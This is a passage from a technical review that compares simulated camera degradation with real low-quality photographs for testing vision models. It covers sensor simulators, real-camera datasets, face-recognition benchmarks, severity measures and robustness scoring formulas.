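Lens blur lowered most networks' scores by only about two points, while Gaussian blur lowered them by 18 to 30. A developer who saw only the Gaussian result might buy a better lens they don't need. But the lens model covers only three blur patterns, and a cheap or badly focused lens could lower scores more.

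The noise results show how much an absolute score depends on the choice of noise model. Xception-71 looks nearly useless with Gaussian noise and partly usable with realistic noise. This does not show that realistic noise is easier to handle than Gaussian noise of the same strength, because the strengths of the two noise models are not calibrated to each other.

Rankings are steadier, with a rank correlation of about 0.8 between the scores for Gaussian and camera noise across the 12 networks that Kamann and Rother compared on these photographs. This supports using simple operations to choose between networks, although the type of noise still affects the order near the top. DilatedNet came second with Gaussian noise and sixth with camera noise.

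### Rendered scenes in VisionSIM

Every photograph already contains some blur and noise, so *VisionSIM* can start from a computer-generated scene instead. It renders the scene once without noise or blur and passes the frames through models of different sensors, so changing the exposure or the sensor requires no new rendering.

To simulate an ordinary camera, the software adds up many closely spaced frames over the exposure time, so moving objects blur and pixels that reach their capacity stop collecting light. It then applies read noise, gain, rounding and in-camera processing. If the frames are too far apart in time, the output shows several faint copies of a moving object instead of a smooth blur. *VisionSIM* renders only as many frames as the motion requires and interpolates the rest, which cut one job from about four hours to four minutes.

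These models reproduce faults that a fixed blur or noise operation would miss. In one simulated driving scene, a pedestrian's sideways motion smeared the signal returning to a laser depth sensor and caused distance errors of more than 3 metres.

The developers also compared two sets of sensors for a robot in a dim, fast-moving scene. An off-the-shelf detector failed with the first set, a conventional camera and an event camera, which records changes in brightness. With the second set, a single-photon camera and a motion sensor, the detector found its target with 90% confidence. Some of the difference may come from the software that first turned each set's raw data into ordinary pictures. The comparison covers only one task, and the developers call it preliminary.

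They checked several sensor models against real devices. For an event camera, the simulated number of events was within 6% of the real one. For a single-photon camera, the simulated detection rate was 0.221 and the real rate was 0.229. They report no such check for an ordinary camera, the kind most vision models use. The standard model of that camera also leaves out lens aberrations and fixed-pattern noise, although users can add them.

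### Guessed cameras and processed photographs

The small error for the single-photon camera arose because the simulation started from ordinary colour video, and the developers didn't know the white balance or tone curve of the camera that had recorded it. Simulations that start from photographs often have this problem.

Many different cameras could have taken the same photograph. In NRTK's drone demonstration, the assumed altitude and ground sample distance fix only the ratio of pixel pitch to focal length. The camera could have 4-micrometre pixels and a 10-millimetre lens, or 20-micrometre pixels and a 51-millimetre lens. At the same F-number and exposure, the larger pixels would collect 25 times as much light.

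The estimated focal length also changes what the results mean. A simulated pitch of 200 micrometres covers about 1.5 metres of ground per pixel behind the shorter lens and 0.3 metres behind the longer one. The demonstration doesn't print its estimate, so a reader can't tell which applies. Reporting the ground sample distance, or the number of pixels across the target, would avoid the ambiguity.

The perfect score in the demonstration's initial check doesn't confirm that the estimated camera settings are right. The "unchanged" image in that check had passed through the simulator with those settings, and the detector still found the same 23 objects. This shows that the estimated camera did little visible harm, but many other cameras would probably have done just as little.

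The tone curve causes a different error. pyBSM accepts a table that links pixel values to scene reflectance, and its documentation stresses the need to account for non-linear encoding. The drone demonstration supplies no table, so the simulator presumably treats file values as proportional to light. If so, it makes the same error as ImageNet-C's shot-noise function. A dark pixel value of 50 would count as 20% of the maximum light, but in a standard sRGB file it represents about 3%. The 2019 satellite study largely avoided this error because its images came with calibration data that converted them to physical units.

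Blur in the source image adds to the simulated blur. If the source camera passes 43% of the contrast of some stripes, as in the telescope example, and the tester simulates an identical camera, the result keeps 43% of that 43%, or 18%. Starting from a much finer image reduces the problem. If both cameras blur a point over the same number of their own pixels, the final blur is about 12% too wide when the source has twice the resolution of the simulated camera, and about 3% too wide when it has four times the resolution.

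Simulating a greater distance also requires a scene in which everything is roughly the same distance from the camera. pyBSM scales the whole image by the same amount, which works well for satellite views. But a street photograph might show a person 20 metres away and a building 100 metres away. If the photographer stepped back another 20 metres, the person would shrink to half their height in the image and the building to 83% of its height. The simulator would halve both, making the building too small and putting the wrong background behind the person.

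### Implausible settings

A parameter in physical units can still have an implausible value. NRTK's sensor module gives example read noise values of 500,000 electrons ("light"), 1 million ("medium") and 10 million ("heavy"), but its default sensor holds only 100,000. These values may come from a different configuration. pyBSM's default capacity is 100 million electrons, and the three values would be 0.5%, 1% and 10% of that.

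The dark current examples are just as extreme. At the "light" setting, 100 billion electrons per second would build up to 3 billion during the default 30-millisecond exposure, or 30,000 times the sensor's capacity. The module's code example uses about 4,000 electrons per second, which adds only 120 electrons over the same exposure.

pyBSM's other defaults err in the opposite direction. Unless the tester sets them, read noise and dark current are zero and the bit depth is 100. An incomplete description of a cheap camera therefore produces an unusually good one.

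Motion blur is also easy to leave out. NRTK's telescope example sets an aircraft speed of 100 metres per second, but pyBSM uses that setting for air turbulence. Motion blur depends on a separate drift rate, which the example leaves at zero, as if the camera tracked the ground perfectly. Without such tracking, the view would shift by up to 3 metres during a 30-millisecond exposure, a smear of more than 160 pixels.

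A datasheet prevents many of these errors. For the Sony IMX455, a sensor that pyBSM's documentation uses as an example, the read noise is between 1.0 and 3.7 electrons and the capacity is 51,000 electrons. But the same example gives a focal length of 35 millimetres for a lens with 200 millimetres in its name. Anyone who copied that value would overestimate the ground sample distance almost sixfold. A quick check is to calculate how many pixels a familiar object should span and then measure it in the simulated image.

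## The case for images from real cameras, and how well simulation predicts them

Testing a vision model on photographs from the camera it will use avoids having to guess the focal length, read noise or tone curve. The photographs already contain that camera's blur, noise, processing and compression, combined as the camera produces them. Researchers who insist on such photographs treat a score on simulated images as a prediction, and trust it only as far as scores on real degraded images confirm it.

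The main objection to simulation is that it usually starts from a photograph that already has another camera's flaws. Köhler, Bätz and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Bridging the Simulated-to-Real Gap*, point out that software has no access to the light that reached the sensor. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, add that processing after capture cannot go beyond the signal the sensor recorded. They doubt that robustness to digital edits carries over to changes in light and camera settings.

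### Photographs of a screen

To test this, Baek and colleagues built ImageNet-ES. They displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures from 200 classes on a large screen in a dark room and photographed them with two ceiling lamps on, then off. For each of the 1,000 test pictures, the camera took five shots with automatic exposure and 27 with manual settings, covering every combination of three sensitivities (ISO), three shutter speeds and three apertures. They photographed the other 1,000 pictures at 64 manual settings each. The dataset contains 202,000 photographs.

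The team then trained six versions of the same network, ResNet-50, and tested them on clean pictures, on ImageNet-C and on the new photographs:

| Changes to the training images | Clean | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping, resizing and flipping only | 85.8% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| Also basic colour changes | 85.8% | 51.7% | 50.4% |
| Also DeepAugment and AugMix | 85.5% | 57.4% | 49.1% |
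| First row, with half the images from ImageNet-ES | 86.0% | 51.8% | 55.8% |
| Second row, with half from ImageNet-ES | 85.8% | 51.4% | 54.5% |
| Third row, with half from ImageNet-ES | 84.0% | 57.9% | 53.7% |

DeepAugment and AugMix, two strong digital augmentations, raised the ImageNet-C score by 5.7 points and lowered the real-camera score by 1.3. A developer who chose among the first three versions by ImageNet-C score would have picked the worst one for this camera. Across all six versions, the correlation between the two scores is about −0.15, although six versions of one network cannot establish a general rule.

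In the same paper, however, a ready-made ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix averaged 61.4% over the manual settings, against 50.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Baek and colleagues list a larger training set for the better model, so the extra data may explain its lead.

ImageNet-ES mostly tests exposure. The brightest combination of shutter speed and aperture lets about 2,600 times as much light reach the sensor as the darkest, and the ISO setting multiplies the brightness range by another 64. Many of the photographs must be almost black or almost white, and Baek and colleagues acknowledge that some lost essential features. The average score is therefore a poor guide to the effects of resolution.

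The dark room may also have distorted the results. With automatic exposure, the ordinary ResNet-50 scored only 32.2%, well below its average with manual settings. Baek and colleagues conclude that automatic exposure suits human taste better than it suits models. But the bright screen in dark surroundings might also have caused the camera's light meter to give a wrong reading, a problem that would matter less in an ordinary street or office.

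Baek and colleagues note that a screen emits its own light and cannot show how light falls on solid objects, so they suggest using prints or real objects instead. A successor dataset, ImageNet-ES-Diverse, uses prints. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), it has six lighting conditions and 192,000 test photographs. Because both datasets vary the camera settings systematically, a tester could simulate each setting from the original picture and compare the model's score on the simulated image with its score on the matching photograph.

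### Two focal lengths or merged pixels

Other datasets pair sharp photographs with coarser ones of the same scene. *Toward Real-World Single Image Super-Resolution* (Cai, Zeng and colleagues, 2019) describes one, RealSR, which has 595 usable pairs from 234 scenes, photographed with a Canon and a Nikon camera at focal lengths of 105, 50, 35 and 28 millimetres. A shorter focal length, like a greater distance, leaves the noise and lens blur of each pixel as strong as before, whereas plain downscaling reduces both.

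The pairs are for super-resolution, software that reconstructs a sharp image from a coarse one. A super-resolution network learns to reverse a particular degradation, so its success on real pairs indicates how closely its training images resembled real ones. Cai and colleagues scored each result by peak signal-to-noise ratio. At double the resolution, plain bicubic enlargement scored 32.61 dB. A network called VDSR scored 32.63 dB after training on images shrunk with a bicubic filter, 32.65 dB after training on several simulated degradations, and 33.64 dB after training on real pairs.

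That comparison favours the real pairs, because they came from the same two cameras as the test photographs. When the team trained a network, RCAN, on one camera's images and tested it on the other's, RCAN kept between 55% and 83% of its improvement over bicubic enlargement, depending on the scale and which camera was used for training. So real photographs are fully realistic only for the camera that took them. *Component Divide-and-Conquer for Real-World Image Super-Resolution* (2020), which introduces a similar dataset, warns that models trained on one real collection may do poorly on another.

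RealSR also contains little of the noise or motion blur of a cheap camera, because Cai and colleagues used a tripod and low ISO settings and discarded blurred shots. Zooming changed the exposure, distortion and optical centre, which the team had to correct in software. *Learning to Zoom-in via Learning to Zoom-out* (2020) reports severe misalignment in such pairs even after correction. Such misalignment is a serious problem for super-resolution, where testers score the output pixel by pixel, but a shift of a pixel or two hardly matters when testing a classifier.

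Köhler and colleagues avoided the alignment problem in their SupER dataset by keeping the lens fixed and merging blocks of 2 by 2, 3 by 3 or 4 by 4 pixels on the sensor. This imitates a coarser sensor, whereas RealSR imitates a shorter focal length. They recorded more than 80,000 monochrome images of 14 laboratory scenes and tested 19 super-resolution methods. Simulated images often made the methods look better than they were. The simulated and real results correlated only weakly, and some of the best methods in simulation did worse than others on real images.

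Some of this gap comes from using the wrong simulation. *Camera Lens Super-Resolution* (2019), which photographed 100 postcards at two focal lengths, found that bicubic downscaling underestimates the real loss. *Toward Real-world Image Super-resolution via Hardware-based Adaptive Degradation Models* (2021) describes a simulation fitted to the SupER camera. A network trained on its output beat one trained on bicubic images and came close to one trained on real pairs. This result supports the use of simulation, although the fitting required real photographs.

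All these experiments measure reconstruction. An error in the simulated blur may greatly affect a network that has to reverse the blur, but have much less effect on a classifier that only has to work despite it.

### Faces that were small from the start

Face recognition provides a more direct test. Cheng, Zhu and Gong (2018), in *Low-Resolution Face Recognition*, collected TinyFace, a set of 169,403 faces from web photographs, none larger than 32 by 32 pixels and averaging about 20 by 16. For comparison, they downscaled the same number of large web faces to that average size and divided them into training and test sets in the same way. Each recogniser was given a face and had to find the same person in a gallery of other pictures.

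| Recogniser | Correct person ranked | Small from the start | Downscaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CentreFace | First | 32.1% | 39.2% |
| CentreFace | In the top 20 | 44.5% | 63.4% |
| VggFace | First | 30.4% | 34.8% |
| VggFace | In the top 20 | 40.4% | 46.8% |

Cheng, Zhu and Gong also built a larger benchmark, QMUL-SurvFace, from surveillance footage (*Surveillance Face Recognition Challenge*, 2018). It contains 463,507 faces of 15,573 people, with an average size of 24 by 20 pixels. They again compared these with web faces downscaled to the same size. With a threshold that raised a false alarm for 30% of strangers, CentreFace placed the right person in its top 20 for 27.3% of the surveillance faces and 39.9% of the downscaled ones. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the figures were 13.8% and 14.0%, so a tester who used only that stricter threshold would have thought the downscaled faces were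 an almost perfect substitute.

Downscaled faces were easier in both benchmarks, but the type of degradation is only one possible reason. The two sets show different people, in different poses and light. Someone whose face fills a photograph has often posed for it, while a tiny face may belong to a passer-by. Pixel count clearly isn't the only thing that makes the faces in QMUL-SurvFace hard, since CentreFace did better on those up to 20 pixels wide than on wider ones (32.9% against 25.0%), although another recogniser, SphereFace, did much worse on the smaller faces (13.9% against 26.2%).

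The selection of real faces may bias the comparison too. The team used an automatic detector to find them, so both collections lack faces too degraded for it to find. This probably makes the real faces look easier than they are in practice. And since websites often shrink uploaded photographs, software may have produced some of TinyFace's "native" low resolution.

A later experiment is more informative because it used the same models on both kinds of image. In *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data*, Luevano, Öztürk and colleagues (2026) trained a small recogniser on faces shrunk to different widths and then enlarged to 112 pixels. They tested it on downscaled faces and on TinyFace. For TinyFace they tried two methods of alignment, the step that crops each face to a standard position. This table gives accuracy for downscaled faces and mean average precision for TinyFace,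 which is higher when all pictures of the right person rank near the top.

| Training faces | Downscaled faces | TinyFace, learned alignment | TinyFace, padded crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full resolution | 78.9 | 52.6 | 47.2 |
| Shrunk to 56 pixels | 80.3 | 54.7 | 49.3 |
| Shrunk to 28 pixels | 80.7 | 49.3 | 48.5 |

Training at 28 pixels gives slightly better results on the downscaled test, but training at 56 gives better results on both TinyFace tests. Luevano and colleagues attribute this reversal mainly to the simulated degradation, because the models they compared shared the same alignment. But changing the alignment reduced the 56-pixel model's lead from 5.4 points to 0.8, so alignment also strongly affects how large the reversal looks.

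Another method in the study, which places a small network in front of a fixed recogniser to adjust each image, failed more consistently. At all four settings the team tried, it improved results on downscaled faces but worsened them on TinyFace with padded crops. A developer testing only on downscaled faces would have added a harmful component to the system.

More elaborate simulation did not solve the problem. Luevano and colleagues also trained a version on faces with random blur, noise and JPEG compression, and it scored 53.7 on TinyFace with learned alignment, a point below the 56-pixel version. But they had also changed this network to accept 32-pixel images directly, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the more realistic degradation.

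### Correlation across many models

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared how simulated and real degradation affect networks that label every pixel of a street photograph. They trained all the networks on Cityscapes, a collection of clear street scenes. They then tested them on Cityscapes pictures with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions applied at severity level 3, and on ACDC, a set of real street photographs taken at night or in rain, snow or fog.

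| Simulated corruption | Real condition | Correlation of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that simulated corruptions are a reliable proxy on average, and that researchers don't need to photograph the real conditions. That goes too far, given their results for fog and night. The correlations are also uncertain, because the study lists only 26 combinations of network design and backbone for Cityscapes. If those were independent, the 95% range would be about 0.53 to 0.89 for the overall correlation and −0.13 to 0.60 for night.

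The study provides only indirect evidence about low-resolution or noisy cameras. It tests weather and light, and never compares pixelation with images from a low-resolution sensor or simulated noise with images from a noisy one. Real night photographs contain sensor noise, but the study paired them with ImageNet-C's brightness corruption, which makes pictures lighter. The weak correlation for night therefore doesn't show how well simulations of a dark scene would predict results on real night photographs.

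Networks' scores on simulated frost predicted their scores in real fog better than their scores on simulated fog did. Frost on a lens looks little like fog, so some of the correlation may arise because better networks score higher under any corruption.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, had already tried to remove this effect. Suppose one model falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on a harder one, while another falls from 90% to 76%. The second has the higher score on the harder test, but the first lost much less. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a trend that predicts accuracy on the harder test from standard accuracy, and measured how far each model lay above or below it:

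effective robustness = accuracy on the harder test − accuracy that the trend predicts

"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Effective robustness to simulated corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a newly collected set of photographs that replicates the original test set. However, ImageNetV2 contains ordinary web photographs, not pictures from degraded cameras, and the models are now old. The paper's lasting contribution is its method, which separates what a corruption test adds from what a clean test already shows.

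The 0.24 is compatible with the later study's 0.759, because the later figure comes from correlating the scores themselves without first removing the effect of clean accuracy. That effect can be large. For the 11 ready-made models that Baek and colleagues tested on ImageNet-ES, the rank correlation between accuracy on the original pictures and average accuracy over the manual camera settings is about 0.93, so a tester could have ranked these models almost correctly without degrading any images.

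### Rankings and the size of the drop

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It would be perfect even if every real score were 20 points below the simulated one. The correlation of 0.759 supports using simulated corruptions to compare models, but it is not evidence that a 10-point loss in simulation means a 10-point loss on real images.

In these face benchmarks, tests on downscaled images correctly predicted which option was better but overstated by how much. CentreFace beat VggFace on both downscaled faces and the real low-resolution faces in TinyFace. Its lead in how often it placed the right person in the top 20 was 16.6 points on the downscaled faces but only 4.1 on TinyFace. On QMUL-SurvFace, putting a super-resolution network called SRCNN in front of CentreFace lowered its score by 1.8 points at the 30% false-alarm rate. The same step lowered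 it by 13.3 points on downscaled faces, about seven times as much.

Rankings from simulated tests are less dependable when the models score similarly or differ mainly in how they were trained for degraded images. The training widths in Luevano and colleagues' experiment changed order on real photographs, as did the first three networks in the ImageNet-ES table. A simulated test is therefore a poor way to choose between two good models, though it is a reasonable way to reject a clearly weak one.

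A requirement such as "find 80% of people at 100 metres" depends on the size of the drop in accuracy, so the tester has to check it with real pictures. A few hundred may be enough. With 400 independent labelled photographs, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 5 points, which is small enough to detect an error as large as the 12.6-point gap between downscaled and surveillance faces.

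### NRTK's validation status

NRTK's *Validation and Trust* (last updated 26 February 2026) makes much the same distinction between comparison and prediction. It recommends the toolkit for comparing models and finding possible weaknesses, but rules out using it for "precise predictions of real-world performance" or as the only evidence that a model works.

By that date, the developers had verified that the code computes its formulas correctly, gives repeatable results, checks its parameters and works with related tools. These checks cannot show that the formulas match how a real camera behaves. The developers listed realism as in progress and were collecting real degraded images for comparison. Tests on real-world datasets and independent validation were also unfinished. Some of the data are not public, so those results will be harder for outsiders to check.

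One ongoing study examines whether a model's internal features change steadily and predictably as degradation gets stronger. A simulator could pass that test even if its degradation were stronger or weaker than a real camera's. For example, the features might still change smoothly if the simulator made every blur twice as wide as the real one.

The developers planned a comparison for March 2026 that addresses strength directly. It would compare the distances that pyBSM simulates with real distances on the ground for detecting people in long-distance video, under known atmospheric conditions and sensor settings. Suppose a detector starts to miss most people at 300 metres in the simulation but at 200 metres in the field. The simulator might still rank detectors correctly, but anyone who used it to decide where to place a camera would leave a gap of 100 metres.

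### Limits of real photographs

Supporters of simulation reply that real test images take a lot of time and work to produce. The amount varies greatly with the task. For ImageNet-ES, the programmed pauses between shots add up to roughly 60 hours, which is manageable for 2,000 pictures that already have labels. Doing the same for all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures would take about two months of continuous shooting. For TinyFace, checking the detected faces alone took about 280 hours of human work. Outdoor trials also depend on the weather, as the foggy flights in Croatia showed.

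Real photographs can also leave the cause of a failure unclear. If a recogniser does badly on surveillance footage, the developer doesn't know whether to buy a sharper lens, add light or train on more side views of faces. A controlled room like the one used for ImageNet-ES gives some of the control of simulation, but the camera photographs screens or prints instead of real scenes.

Nobody can take photographs with a camera that does not exist yet. The designers in the 2019 satellite study, for example, could not launch a satellite for every focal length they wanted to compare. The best available check in such cases is to simulate an existing camera, confirm that the result matches its real photographs, and then change the settings towards the planned design. The check becomes weaker as the design moves further from the measured camera.

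## How degradation strength and loss of accuracy are measured

Each benchmark chooses its own settings for each severity level and type of degradation, so a requirement that a detector "work at severity 3" has no fixed meaning. Even within ImageNet-C, the mildest Gaussian noise alters an image about as much as the strongest pixelation.

That comparison uses measurements Becker and colleagues made for their benchmark, COCO-Degradation. Of its 59 transformations, 19 follow ImageNet-C, 24 come from research on how people judge image quality, and 16 imitate camera faults such as a damaged focus motor. For each level, the researchers compared degraded images with their clean originals using three measures and averaged the results.

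Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) depends only on the differences between pixel values:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀ ( 255² / mean squared difference )

For 8-bit images, a root-mean-square error of 10 brightness levels gives a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 28.1 dB, and doubling the error lowers the PSNR by 6 dB. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows, and equals 1 for identical images. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) passes both images through a neural network and measures how much their internal features differ, so 0 means no difference.

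| ImageNet-C transformation | Measure | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixelation | PSNR (dB) | 27.7 | 26.8 | 24.5 | 24.1 | 23.5 |
| Pixelation | 1 − SSIM | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.008 |
| Pixelation | LPIPS | 0.108 | 0.143 | 0.227 | 0.295 | 0.340 |
| Gaussian noise | PSNR (dB) | 22.3 | 19.0 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 10.6 |
| Gaussian noise | LPIPS | 0.329 | 0.419 | 0.513 | 0.595 | 0.664 |

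Over the five levels of pixelation, the typical pixel error grows from about 11 to 17 brightness levels. PSNR drops unevenly, by 2.3 dB from level 2 to level 3 but only 0.4 dB from level 3 to level 4. LPIPS rises throughout, but the SSIM measure falls back at level 4.

Elastic stretching is even more irregular. Its PSNR is 12.8 dB at level 2 and 18.7 dB at level 3, so level 3 is much milder than level 2, and a detector that recovers at level 3 does so because the images are easier. The benchmark also stretches the image without moving the boxes that mark the correct answers, which lowers scores even when the detector locates objects correctly.

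### One name, two strengths

ImageNet-C and ARNIQA, a program that rates image quality, both have a transformation called Gaussian blur. Becker and colleagues measured both:

| Source of the blur | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, PSNR (dB) | 27.5 | 24.3 | 22.9 | 21.9 | 20.8 |
| ARNIQA, PSNR (dB) | 50.0 | 35.6 | 27.4 | 24.2 | 21.3 |

A PSNR of 50 dB means no measurable change, so ARNIQA's level 1 leaves the image effectively unchanged. ImageNet-C's level 2 closely matches ARNIQA's level 4 in both PSNR and LPIPS (0.316 and 0.300). Becker and colleagues' software library, imdeg, can do this matching automatically. The user specifies a measured strength, and the library applies the nearest of the five existing levels, so it cannot degrade an image beyond the strongest level.

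For the same matched pair, however, 1 − SSIM is 0.009 with ImageNet-C's blur and 0.202 with ARNIQA's. The two blurs are nearly equal in strength, so a gap this large suggests that the study calculated SSIM on different scales for the two sources. Until someone resolves this, PSNR and LPIPS are safer for comparing the two sources.

Measuring strength can also reveal broken transformations. Five of the 24 transformations from image-quality research, including impulse noise and quantisation, have a PSNR of 50 dB at every strength level. ARNIQA's pixelation stays at 8.5 dB, a typical error of 96 brightness levels, while its LPIPS rises from 0.196 to 0.547. Coarser blocks should increase the pixel error, so the constant PSNR is more likely to come from a software fault, perhaps in the range of the pixel values, than from pixelation itself.

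### Cause and visible effect

Becker and colleagues label each degradation with the stage where it arises and its main visible effect. The stages are the environment, the sensor and optics, image processing, and data transfer. The 11 effects include noise, blur and loss of resolution, and the combinations of stage and effect form 12 groups.

The double label separates degradations that look alike. Poor focus, camera movement and in-camera smoothing all blur an image, but blur from poor focus depends on the aperture, blur from movement depends on the exposure time, and blur from smoothing depends on a software filter. A detector that stays accurate under one kind of blur may fail under another.

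Pixelation counts as image processing because software creates it in these benchmarks. A sensor with too few pixels would produce a similar effect at a different stage, so it is an open question whether a pixelation score applies to such a sensor.

Becker and colleagues tested how these differences affect a model by running the object detector YOLOv10-m at every level, with three other detectors as a check. ImageNet-C's transformations generally did more harm than those from image-quality research at the same level number. Some of that gap may come from the five transformations that apparently changed nothing. Camera faults caused more abrupt failures. Their levels can be just as misleading, since all five levels of the "broken sensor" fault measure 19.1 dB and so amount to a single level.

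Measures such as PSNR and LPIPS describe how much an image has changed, not how hard it has become to interpret. ImageNet-C's fog at level 1 has a PSNR of 13.9 dB, more than 10 dB below pixelation at level 3, yet its LPIPS is slightly lower (0.206 against 0.227). Fog shifts the brightness of nearly every pixel but leaves many outlines visible. Becker and colleagues therefore use the measures to describe degradation, not to predict a detector's loss of accuracy.

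### Three ways to set the steps

ImageNet-C sets strength in fixed steps, while sensor simulators use physical units such as ground sample distance or electrons per pixel.

Image width is a simpler unit, and its meaning is still clear. *LR0.FM* (Pathak, Marjit and colleagues, 2025) shrank test images to widths of 128, 64, 32 and 16 pixels before enlarging them for the classifier. ImageNet-C's strongest pixelation, level 5, reduces the width from 224 pixels to 56, so LR0.FM's strongest setting keeps about a twelfth as many pixels in total. The classifiers in LR0.FM first lost noticeable accuracy at a width of 64 pixels, and ImageNet-C goes below that width only at level 5.

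Researchers on image quality instead space their steps by how different the images look to people. Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026), in *REALIS*, aimed for something similar when testing programs that detect AI-generated images. They set five levels for each of 35 transformations, intending level 1 to be barely perceptible and level 5 to be severe but still recognisable. Their measurements show how loosely the levels meet that aim:

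| REALIS transformation | PSNR, level 1 | PSNR, level 5 | SSIM, level 1 | SSIM, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | No change | 24.5 dB | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| JPEG compression | 36.9 dB | 28.0 dB | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Pixelation | 25.7 dB | 21.8 dB | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Shot noise | 17.8 dB | 10.0 dB | 0.36 | 0.13 |

Shot noise at level 1 has a typical error of about 33 brightness levels, which most viewers would notice at once. It alters the image more than pixelation at level 5. Gushchin and colleagues caution that the degradation levels are settings specific to each operation, "not a common perceptual distance".

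The table is also relevant to the SSIM puzzle in COCO-Degradation. REALIS's pixelation has a 1 − SSIM of 0.15 to 0.28, dozens of times the values Becker and colleagues report for ImageNet-C's pixelation at a similar PSNR. The two use different images and kernels, but that could hardly explain so large a gap, so the ImageNet-C values are probably the ones on an unusual scale.

Even well-spaced perceptual steps would have a drawback for testing models, because people and networks find different changes difficult. Physical units are better for a test that must guide a purchase. For a general stress test, benchmark steps are adequate if the tester publishes each step's measured strength.

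### Chains of degradations

REALIS also combines degradations, which often occur together in real images. For each image, the software picks one to five groups of degradations, such as blur, noise or compression. It takes one transformation from each group, draws a separate strength for each and applies them in random order. Afterwards it adds an invisible watermark to 35% of the images, shrinks 75% of them to between 0.3 and 0.8 of their original width and saves them all as high-quality JPEGs. It records the full chain of changes for every image.

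A tester can use these records to look up results by transformation and strength, but not to isolate the effect of a single transformation. An image whose chain includes blur has also gone through an average of 2.7 other groups of transformations, before any watermark or shrinking. If detectors do badly on such images, some of their errors are due to the other steps.

Average results also depend on how often each strength occurs. Gushchin and colleagues describe mild and extreme levels as rare, but in the released images level 5 accounts for about 23% of the draws, nearly as much as level 4. An average over these images therefore reflects fairly heavy processing.

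The chains are a better match for images that people edit and share online than for images from a poor camera. Shrinking comes near the end, so it can average away noise from earlier steps. A tester could keep REALIS's method of recording chains and replace the random order with the order in which the steps occur in a camera.

### Scores for lost accuracy

Once the tester has the model's accuracy on clean and degraded images, two simple scores follow:

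accuracy drop = clean accuracy − degraded accuracy

relative robustness = degraded accuracy / clean accuracy

A model that falls from 80% to 60% has a drop of 20 points and a relative robustness of 75%. For ImageNet-C's AlexNet-based score, let E(s) be the model's error rate at severity level s. The model's corruption error for one type of corruption is

corruption error = 100 × [ E(1) + … + E(5) ] / [ AlexNet's E(1) + … + E(5) ]

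The mean corruption error is the average over all 15 types. Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative version, which subtracts each model's clean error first:

relative corruption error = 100 × ( mean E − clean E ) / ( AlexNet's mean E − AlexNet's clean E )

The best model on the same data can depend on which of these scores is used. The following table shows the scores for pixelation, calculated from Hendrycks and Dietterich's results with accuracy averaged over the five levels.

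| Pixelation | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | Which looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 56.5% | 76.1% | ResNet-50 |
| Average degraded accuracy | 28.2% | 44.7% | ResNet-50 |
| Accuracy drop | 28.3 points | 31.4 points | AlexNet |
| Relative robustness | 50% | 59% | ResNet-50 |
| Corruption error | 100 | 77 | ResNet-50 |
| Relative corruption error | 100 | 111 | AlexNet |

ResNet-50 is the better choice for pixelated images because it gets far more of them right. AlexNet loses fewer points partly because its accuracy was lower to begin with. Degraded accuracy is therefore the first measure to consider when choosing a model, and the drop or the ratio is useful for judging how much a better camera might help.

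Dividing by AlexNet's errors also gives the corruption types unequal weight. AlexNet's average error is 56.5% for brightness changes and 92.3% for impulse noise, so an extra percentage point of error on brightness raises the mean corruption error 1.6 times as much as one on impulse noise. The relative version makes the weights even more unequal. JPEG compression adds only 17 points to AlexNet's error, and dividing by this small number gives the compact network SqueezeNet a score of 229.

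### Models near chance

Relative robustness is misleading when a model is hardly better than guessing on clean pictures. LR0.FM includes pictures of 100 types of aircraft, on which random guessing would be right 1% of the time. One version of the vision-language model ALBEF scored 2.7% on the clean pictures and 1.0% at 16 pixels wide. It had lost all its ability to tell aircraft apart, but its relative robustness was 37%, among the highest in the benchmark at that width.

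Pathak and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the relative robustness by a factor that approaches zero as clean accuracy approaches chance:

corrected robustness = relative robustness × ( 1 − e^(−200 g²) )

Here g is the clean accuracy minus the chance level, both as fractions. For ALBEF, g is 0.027 − 0.010 = 0.017, so 200 g² is about 0.058 and the factor is 0.056. The corrected score is 37% × 0.056, or about 2%.

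Pathak and colleagues chose the constant of 200 by judgement, as a compromise between 100 and 500. With this value, a model 5 points above chance keeps 39% of its relative robustness, one 10 points above keeps 86%, and one 20 points above keeps practically all of it.

The correction doesn't account for the model's accuracy on degraded images, because the factor depends only on clean accuracy. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten classes, the same version of ALBEF fell from 19.4% to 7.7%, which is below the 10% chance level, but its corrected score was still 33%. In a task with two equally common classes, a classifier that was perfect on clean images and only guessed on degraded ones would score 50% with or without the correction.

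Gushchin and colleagues use a formula that handles such cases better. It measures how much of the model's advantage over chance survives:

retained margin = ( degraded score − chance ) / ( clean score − chance )

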